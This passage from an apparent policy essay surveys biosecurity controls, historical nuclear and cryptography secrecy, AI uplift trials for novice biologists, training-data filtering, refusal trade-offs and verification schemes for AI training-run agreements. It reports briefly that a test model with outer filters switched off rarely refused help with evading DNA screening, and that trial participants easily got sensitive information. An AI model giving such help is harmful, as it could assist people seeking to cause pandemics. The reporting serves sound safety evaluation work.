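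Universal screening would still not stop anyone from collecting a germ from nature or stealing one from a laboratory. But the people it could stop are among the most dangerous, because they want something that is hard to find elsewhere. It would also burden honest scientists far less than limits on AI chips burden honest companies, because most orders contain nothing suspicious and would go through as usual.

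### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doesn't expect any control on DNA to last. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he warned that thousands of people might soon be able to start a pandemic. His plan, "delay, detect, defend", uses controls to gain time for other protections.

Delay means screening all DNA orders, making laboratories liable for disasters they cause, and persuading governments to stop looking for viruses that could cause pandemics. He compares this last measure to the nuclear test ban. Ending the search would delay an attack by years, because a malicious person can't copy a virus that nobody has identified. But it would also end research that scientists hope will help them prepare vaccines.

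Detection means routinely sequencing the genetic material in sewage and in samples from travellers, and looking for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common, even if nobody has seen it before. This would reveal outbreaks weeks earlier. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 28 days earlier means finding it seven doublings sooner, when it is 128 times smaller.

Defence means stopping infection without waiting for a vaccine, which would probably come too late against several new viruses at once. Esvelt wants very good masks for the workers who keep food, water and electricity flowing, along with cleaner indoor air and lamps that kill germs without harming people. Such measures don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once they block more than

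1 − 1/3, or two thirds, of infections.

They would also work against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, so the money would not be wasted if no attacker ever appeared.

Esvelt's plan is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, but he can name the equipment it needs and say how well it has to work.

### Gain-of-function research

Some of the research Esvelt would stop is called "gain of function", meaning experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists have argued about it since two studies of bird flu in 2011, and the United States stopped funding some of it between 2014 and 2017. The argument became much angrier after Covid-19, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory and others think the evidence points to animals.

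In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. It also suspended such work in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order set a 120-day deadline, but the White House took until July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives the policy's details.

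The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a germ spread or evade the immune system and those that bring back an extinct one. An independent board, rather than the agency funding the research, will review doubtful projects. The rules apply to every germ, not just a list of the most dangerous. A violator can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

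Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks its vague wording could make it too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The worry that it will restrict too much has some basis, since 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

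In 1976 a scientist could look up an experiment and find the containment level it needed. The new policy is vague, so scientists and universities have to judge for themselves whether a project might produce something seriously harmful, and they risk losing five years' funding if they get it wrong. Many will probably avoid any project that might qualify. A clear ban on a few experiments would deter fewer useful projects and might stop just as many dangerous ones.

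The policy halts these experiments only for people who need American public money. Restricting privately funded laboratories would take a new law, and the policy can't stop foreign governments from paying for the same experiments.

### Mirror life

The seven banned categories include mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

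In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in *Science* that nobody make mirror bacteria. They included Nobel laureates and researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade.

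These scientists were familiar with containment but rejected it for mirror bacteria. They considered crippling the bacteria so that they could not survive outside a laboratory, as biologists had done with ordinary bacteria after Asilomar. But accidents could still happen, and somebody could deliberately repair a weakened bacterium. A one in 100 million chance of survival was acceptable for a strain that was probably harmless, but not for an organism that might kill much of life on earth if a few cells survived.

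Halting work on mirror bacteria would also mean giving up little. Scientists can make individual mirror molecules chemically, and these may be useful as drugs, so the 2024 proposal would let that work continue. No company sells a product that depends on a mirror bacterium, and no patient is waiting for one. Joy's call in 2000 to abandon whole fields would have meant giving up far more. Cobb sensibly concludes from this that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality.

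The scientists' appeal has no legal force, and opinion is still divided about banning something so distant. But under a new policy, the American government refuses to fund the work, so the appeal has already influenced at least one large government. Opponents of superintelligence would like to repeat this success. They also fear something that could escape and might be impossible to stop, but they are asking very rich companies to give up their main goal.

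### Is biotechnology a better model for AI?

In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky argues that governments should model AI regulation on biotechnology rather than nuclear technology. Javorsky is a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. In Javorsky's account, the public first knew nuclear energy as a bomb, then through accidents such as Chernobyl, and has distrusted it ever since. But biologists banned biological weapons early and accepted strict rules on everything else. They still built a large industry and, in 2020, developed a new kind of vaccine at record speed.

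Her point about trust is plausible, although she exaggerates in saying that few countries will use nuclear power, since about thirty do. The weapons treaty is a much worse example than she suggests. She credits it with pausing the biological arms race, but the Soviet Union sped up its weapons program after signing. If governments copied that treaty for AI, they would have a good definition of what was forbidden but no way to tell who was doing it.

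The rules for medicines and laboratories are better evidence for her argument, and they show that strict regulation can coexist with rapid progress. They work because a drug company can't sell a medicine without approval and most academic biologists can't work without grants. AI companies in the United States need neither, so Congress would have to pass a law to create similar leverage.

AI resembles biology in the ways that make control difficult, since people can copy a model's weights as easily as they can grow bacteria. But biologists could relax their rules on recombinant DNA within a few years because every test suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Experience with AI models has been less reassuring, as the software flaws that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview suggest.

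## Can dangerous knowledge be restricted without censorship?

DNA companies that screen their orders keep a product from some customers, but they don't hide any fact about biology. An AI company goes further when it trains a model to refuse questions about viruses, since the answers may be in a university library. Suleyman wrote that containment would mean "real censorship". Whether he is right depends on the restriction, and four questions help to sort one kind from another:

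- Does it restrict a material such as plutonium, a service such as printing DNA, a working tool such as a computer program, or an idea?
- Who decides? A scientist who holds back her own paper is using her freedom, while a government that bans the paper is taking it away.
- Is the rule public, and can people appeal to someone independent?
- Do vetted researchers keep access, so that they can continue the work and check whether the danger is real?

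Whether a rule is censorship depends mainly on what it restricts. A ban on possessing plutonium still lets people write whatever they like about it. A law against publishing an idea is censorship even if it includes a good appeals process, though it may sometimes be justified.

### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction from Nazi Germany by persuasion alone. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists needed to know whether each split released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on this in Paris, and asked him not to publish the answer. Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April. By the end of April, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about uranium. Szilard and Enrico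 Fermi, who had been holding back similar results in New York, saw no reason to wait and published too.

Voluntary secrecy fails if one group publishes. If ten laboratories could each make a discovery, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that they all do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Szilard did better in 1940, when much of Europe was at war. He got a reluctant Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists later made their own measurement, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement mattered. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. This worked so well that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy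 Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign in 2015, thought it had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Hatz. Grace also found that it probably contributed to the more formal censorship that followed. That is a drawback, but the campaign itself was not censorship, because Szilard had no power over Joliot-Curie, who considered his request and turned it down.

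### Secret from birth

Normally information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. Such information was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would be safe. Lawyers came to call it "born secret" because, on the government's reading, the rule applied from the moment somebody had the idea, even if that person was a private citizen who had never seen a government document. Anyone who passed on restricted data to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

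The Commission released a great deal of information in the 1950s, especially about reactors, and scientists with security clearances could see much of the rest. But the law restricted ideas, and the government decided which ones. A physicist without a clearance could read the law but not the list of secrets, so she might break the law without knowing it.

The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine planned to publish his article. He wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article in March. The judge doubted that it would enable anyone to build a hydrogen bomb,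 but he feared that it might help a country get one sooner, and he thought that a mistaken decision to allow publication could never be undone.

The ban lasted about six months. Meanwhile, a researcher found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can make a citizen's own ideas secret.

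Suing was probably a mistake even as a way to protect the secret. Without the case, few people would have read Morland's article, and those who did would have had to guess whether it was right. By suing, the government revealed that it was close. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, which isn't surprising, since a country would have needed a working fission bomb first.

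### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much protection secrecy gave. The "Nth country" was whichever country got the bomb next. The laboratory hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design a bomb using only public information. Three took part, putting in about three years' work between them before the experiment ended in April 1967. Livermore's experts apparently judged the design credible. The government has published only a heavily censored summary and still keeps secret what the physicists worked out from public sources.

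Three person-years is very little compared with the effort it took to produce the material. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 per cent. If newcomers could repeat the design work from public sources, then by the 1960s secrecy about the basic theory gave very little protection, and the material must have been the main barrier. The history of proliferation fits this, since far more countries have had capable physicists than enrichment plants.

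The experiment's one large gap was that nobody built the bomb, so the physicists didn't have to shape metal, make parts fit or find out why a component had failed.

### Skills that nobody can publish

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this gap matters a great deal. American weapon designers told them in interviews that calculations never fully settled whether a design would work. Designers relied on judgement they had learned over years from older colleagues and from nuclear tests. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every designer retired without training a successor, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them would have to rediscover some of the skill.

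The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, although its spies had supplied a detailed description. This delay may show the importance of tacit knowledge, but it supports the importance of material at least as well, because the Soviet Union spent much of that time finding uranium and building a reactor. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for advanced weapons than for a crude first bomb.

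Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. A new Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another plant had already made, even with written instructions and experienced staff. She also found that secrecy inside weapons programmes damaged them, because it kept scientists from talking to and learning from one another.

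Biology's raw materials are not scarce, so protection has to depend more on a lack of skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work with the biosecurity research group SecureBio, warn against treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to acquire. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision, or in weeks alone, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so the basic skills are common, and Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to harm require only those. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from state programmes that were trying to produce reliable weapons in quantity, a much harder task, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

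If a lack of skill stops people from building dangerous weapons, governments can keep that skill from spreading without restricting what anyone publishes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid thousands of its weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. This put no new limits on what the scientists could say or write.

### Codes that became weapons

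In 1954 the United States classified cryptography, the science of codes, as a munition, the same legal category as tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. This caused little trouble while only armies and diplomats used codes. Then banks began to need them, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, disliked this research. From the early 1980s it ran a voluntary scheme in which academics were asked to submit their papers before publication, and it rarely asked for changes.

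The export rules were harder to live with. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer, while they sold versions with 128-bit keys at home. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version was

2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ times as hard to break by trying every key.

In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using computers that he could borrow.

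By then foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years deciding whether to charge him with exporting a weapon, then dropped the case. Exporting the program on a disk required a licence but exporting a printed book did not, so his supporters published the source code as a book, and people in Europe scanned it into their computers.

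In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption with a spare key for the police. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and the government dropped it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a licence to publish his own encryption program, sued and won in 1996, when a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In January 2000 the government removed most of the controls on commercial encryption, and later that year an appeals court ruled in another case that source code is speech.

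Export controls on encryption software failed because it was easy to copy, foreigners could write it themselves, and honest businesses badly needed it. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites could still be made to use the weak export keys, fifteen years after anyone had needed them.

AI model weights share the first two weaknesses, but the legal argument may not apply to them as easily. Source code is both a tool and an explanation, because a programmer can read it to learn how it works. Weights are a list of numbers, two trillion of them in this case, and nobody can learn much by reading them. A ban on publishing weights would therefore restrict a tool more than an idea, as long as researchers could still publish papers about how they trained the model.

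### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. It wanted the full versions shared privately with scientists who had a good reason to see them.

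This was managed access, which might have been reasonable, but nobody had built a system for it. Officials would have had to choose who qualified in dozens of countries, including those that had supplied virus samples and felt entitled to the results. They also had to worry about export law and freedom of information requests. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American panel reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

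The Dutch government meanwhile used an export rule written for machine tools to control what Fouchier could publish. It told him that sending his paper to an American journal counted as exporting a dual-use good. He applied for a licence under protest and got it.

The journals were free to ignore the panel's advice, so it was closer to Szilard's letter than to the Atomic Energy Act. The Dutch licence requirement was formally censorship, although the government eventually allowed the paper. The dispute came late, after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference. Deciding whether to fund an experiment is easier than making its results secret afterwards, and it doesn't require censoring anyone.

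### Does AI give novices the missing skill?

An AI model can explain something as many times as a user asks, so it might supply some of the practical knowledge that books leave out. Researchers have tested this by giving some people without laboratory experience access to AI models and the internet, and others access to the internet alone. They call any improvement from the AI models "uplift".

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small trial in which ten Los Alamos employees tried a common and harmless procedure with bacteria. Given two attempts, four of the five people with AI finished, as did three of the five without it. This difference is almost no evidence that AI helped, since seven successes can't split evenly between two groups. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one without,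 a gap that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. An earlier version of the AI also gave wrong instructions, repeatedly telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The AI models ran without their developers' extra safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

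When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Results on computer tasks were very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also tried. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The trial was only partly randomised, and the participants knew which group they were in, but those flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold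 difference.

Other trials show the same split between planning and doing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, reports that Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial in 2025 found no evidence of uplift. But it also lists a 2025 trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores about two and a half times. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

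*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which analyzes the conversations from the 153-person trial, casts doubt on whether the need for hands-on skill still protects everyone. Many participants failed because the AI had given them bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift. The reanalysis is by a team from RAND and SecureBio, and SecureBio is paid to study such risks, but the team's explanation fits what Hong and colleagues had noticed about the models' errors.

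Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for skilled workers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the machines. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and fix some breakdowns, and nobody has shown that a novice could do anything dangerous with it. The owner of such a laboratory can also check what customers ask for, as a DNA company can.

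Less is known about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields they don't know well. A biologist who lacks only one piece of knowledge needs much less help than a novice, and might therefore be more dangerous. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that the trials may also overstate or understate the risk, since volunteers don't have a terrorist's motives or problems. GovAI wants new trials about every six months.

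### Keeping data and tools for vetted users

The US National Institutes of Health already restricts access to some human genetic data to protect patients' privacy. A scientist who wants the data describes her project, her university vouches for her, and a committee decides. Biosecurity researchers would like similar controls on a small amount of new data that could teach an AI model how to make viruses more dangerous. Journals could still publish the findings, but the full dataset, which is more useful to an AI model than to a human reader, would go only to people with a good reason to use it.

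Having a committee vet who can access the data passes most of the tests for avoiding censorship if the committee publishes its criteria and has to explain refusals. It would still favour scientists at well-known universities, and a researcher in a poor country or an amateur might never be approved. Vetting also can't prevent a trusted user from leaking the data.

Developers can also withhold biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins, while publishing papers about how they work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and AISI expects them to get better at it. If they do, withholding a tool will offer less protection, and developers will be tempted to withhold the paper too, which would restrict ideas as well as tools.

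### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text instead of teaching the model to refuse. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI trained models on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject and had little effect on their knowledge of unrelated ones. The reduction also persisted through a good deal of retraining on the removed material, which makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain those to stop refusing.

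Filtering a model's training data takes nothing out of a library, and nobody is punished for reading the excluded documents. But the model lacks the knowledge whether a terrorist or a vaccine researcher asks, and the developer can't restore it for a vetted user without training another version. Filtering also doesn't help if a user or a web search supplies the missing text, because the model can then read it.

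### What refusals cost honest biologists

Refusals can be more selective, especially when a company also puts separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why both help. When OpenAI switched off the outer filters on an early version of its latest model, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with all their safeguards on had always refused these requests.

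Safeguards used to be much weaker. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Stricter filters block more honest questions. Suppose a company's users send it a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that stops nine of those ten and wrongly blocks only one honest question in 200 will block about 5,000 honest questions a day. Most of these will come from students and scientists, some of them working on vaccines.

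*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that counting refusals is too crude a way to judge this trade-off. It separately measured how often safeguards interfered with legitimate requests and how well the models still answered ordinary biology questions. Only two of the six set-ups passed one of its main tests. Managed access for vetted biologists would reduce the damage. GovAI advises companies to develop such safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which is good advice given the bird flu papers.

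### When a restriction becomes censorship

| Case | What it restricts | Who decides | Public rule and appeal | Access for vetted researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szilard's campaign | Ideas | The authors | No formal rule | Yes, through colleagues |
| Restricted data | Ideas | The government | Public law, secret details | Only with a clearance |
| *The Progressive* | An article | The government and a judge | Yes, though partly in secret | Only with a clearance |
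| Cryptography exports | Software, and so ideas | The government | Public rule, weak appeal until the 1990s | Yes at home, but not abroad |
| Bird flu papers | Details of two experiments | The journals, on official advice | Public advice, no formal appeal | Intended but never arranged |
| DNA screening | A service | Companies, increasingly under law | Varies | Yes |
| Managed access to data | Data | A committee | Yes, if well run | Yes |
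| Filtering and refusals | A tool's knowledge and answers | AI companies | General policy public, filters mostly secret | Sometimes |

The restricted data rules and the order against *The Progressive* were censorship, because the government stopped citizens from publishing their own ideas. The ban on research into better training methods in MIRI's draft treaty would also be censorship, at least if it covered publishing as well as experiments. Its supporters might reply that preventing extinction justifies some censorship. That is a serious argument if they are right about the danger, but they should make it openly and not describe the ban as a limit on computers.

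Screening DNA orders and controlling chips are not censorship, because customers who are refused a product can still publish what they know. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to ban the release of the weights of the most dangerous AI models. That ban is harder to classify because it restricts a tool that explains things to people, and a government that could ban the most dangerous models might later ban models that criticised it. A narrow definition of "dangerous", an independent tester and a right of appeal would make that less likely.

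Refusals by AI models differ from censorship in degree. When one company's model won't answer a question, the user can ask another model or read a book. But AI models are becoming the main way that many people look things up. If a government instructed the few leading companies to use the same secret filters, the effect on users would be very close to censorship, even if every book remained available. Companies could reduce this danger now by publishing the categories they block, telling users when a filter has stopped an answer, and letting an outsider review complaints.

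## Could rival states agree on limits and check them?

A government that lets a rival's inspectors into its data centres takes a bigger risk than a company that lets an outsider review its filters, because what the inspectors learn might help the rival in a war.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors who can tell whether a base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Both sides could save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce. Letting inspectors go wherever they liked could end the fear of cheating, which people usually blame for the lack of agreements, but governments refuse because of this risk.

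### Why proof of compliance gives away secrets

Coe and Vaynman's model has two governments, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. The first will keep an agreement if cheating would cost it at least as much, on average, as it would gain. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the two governments save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching government can offer as a reward. G is how much better off a cheating government would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying.

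Suppose that λ is 20 per cent, S is $40 billion, G is $100 billion and k is $2 billion. The right-hand side is then $18 billion, and the agreement holds only if τ is at least 31 per cent. If spies and satellites already provide that chance of detection, the two governments don't need inspectors. If they provide only 10 per cent, inspectors have to supply the rest, and they will also see things unrelated to the agreement. An agreement needs a level of access high enough to reassure one side and low enough to be safe for the other, and sometimes no such level exists.

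The model assumes that an honest government never looks guilty. In practice monitoring produces false alarms, which makes agreement harder still.

History fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but they could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

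In Iraq after the Gulf War, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Inspectors needed to investigate it, but the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing inspections even when it had little left to hide, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the risk that inspections posed to Saddam's own security, but this is too confident because the American government had other reasons to want him gone.

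The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. American negotiators later proposed monitoring a single Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting secrets. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political changes such as a new leader or social unrest can make such agreements possible, because rivals become less sure of what to expect from each other.

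### Three inspections or seven

The governments negotiating a nuclear test ban in early 1963 had no such sensor. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

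Four more inspections would have raised the chance of catching a secret test, but not to certainty. If there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and four were secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 16 per cent chance of catching at least one test with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would choose better than that. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it was prepared to accept, and the Soviet Union also worried that inspectors would spy.

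The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, and most nuclear tests since then have been underground.

American opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavern. This was true, but digging the cavern in secret would have been difficult, and nobody could say exactly how difficult. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to use the same tactic, since someone can always think of another way to cheat and insist that the agreement rule it out.

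### A duty to declare training runs

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. The agreement would be far weaker than a ban, because it would only prevent surprises and neither country would have to stop.

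National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would receive narrow reports on how AI chips had been used and compare them with lists of how many chips each owner had. If the two didn't match, the office could ask to visit the site.

This is similar to nuclear material accounting, and it has the same trouble with small errors. Take 10²⁶ operations as the threshold, and a data centre with 50,000 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. In 30 days it can perform

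50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If its records left a fifth of that unexplained, the gap would be about 10²⁵ operations a month. The owner could use that gap alone to complete an undeclared run above the threshold in ten months.

Inspectors would also have to be quick, because the whole data centre could reach the threshold in less than two months, and one ten times larger could do it in about six days. An inspector who arrives after the model is finished and copied can report what happened, but too late to warn anyone.

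Even honest answers would reveal a lot. Information about chips, networks and electricity might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, which sites did military work and how a leading laboratory organised its training. AI makes this worse because it might combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when a company's next model was due. Governments would also have to consider what future AI systems could work out from reports that the other side had kept.

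Some activity would escape the agreement altogether:

- A government could build a secret data centre.
- A company could split a run between several sites, owners or countries.
- Better training methods could bring a dangerous model under the threshold, and then nobody would have to declare it.
- A developer could give a finished model more time to reason about each problem, which can add new abilities without any new training.

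Daley concludes that the problems make one another worse. Fear of spying makes governments restrict access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Politicians then use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Some experts think AI is too hard to monitor for any of this to work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread through the whole economy. An IAEA inspector can check a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's tanks and aircraft, but someone checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it.

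That is a strong objection to checking what a model can do or what it is for, but a weaker one to Daley's agreement, under which monitors would only have to determine how much computation took place. According to Hatz, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker likewise found that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear verification that has worked, if it focuses on chips and governments prepare early.

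Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. A common objection is that AI is a general capability that depends on factories, energy and talent, rather than a kind of weapon that negotiators can count and cap. Daley's agreement has no cap, so it avoids much of this criticism. Its greater weakness is that a country expecting to win the race has little reason to warn anybody.

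### Can a chip report on itself?

If chips could produce trustworthy reports about their own work, which engineers call attestation, fewer inspectors would have to enter data centres. The manufacturer would put a secret key in each chip and give inspectors a matching public key. During training, the chip would count its operations, regularly make a short "fingerprint" of the model's weights, and sign both with its secret key. Inspectors could use the public key to confirm which chip had sent the report and that nobody had changed it, but they could not reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.

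They could then choose a short stretch of the training at random and have the owner repeat it on a secure computer that both sides trusted. If the new fingerprint did not match the original, the owner would have to explain the difference. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the owner prove mathematically that a run had stayed below the limit without revealing anything else about it.

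Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove to a customer that they are genuine and are running approved software. But they were not designed to give a foreign government a reliable count of every operation, and a chip's owner has much longer to tamper with it than a thief does. In October 2025 university researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and a government could spend far more.

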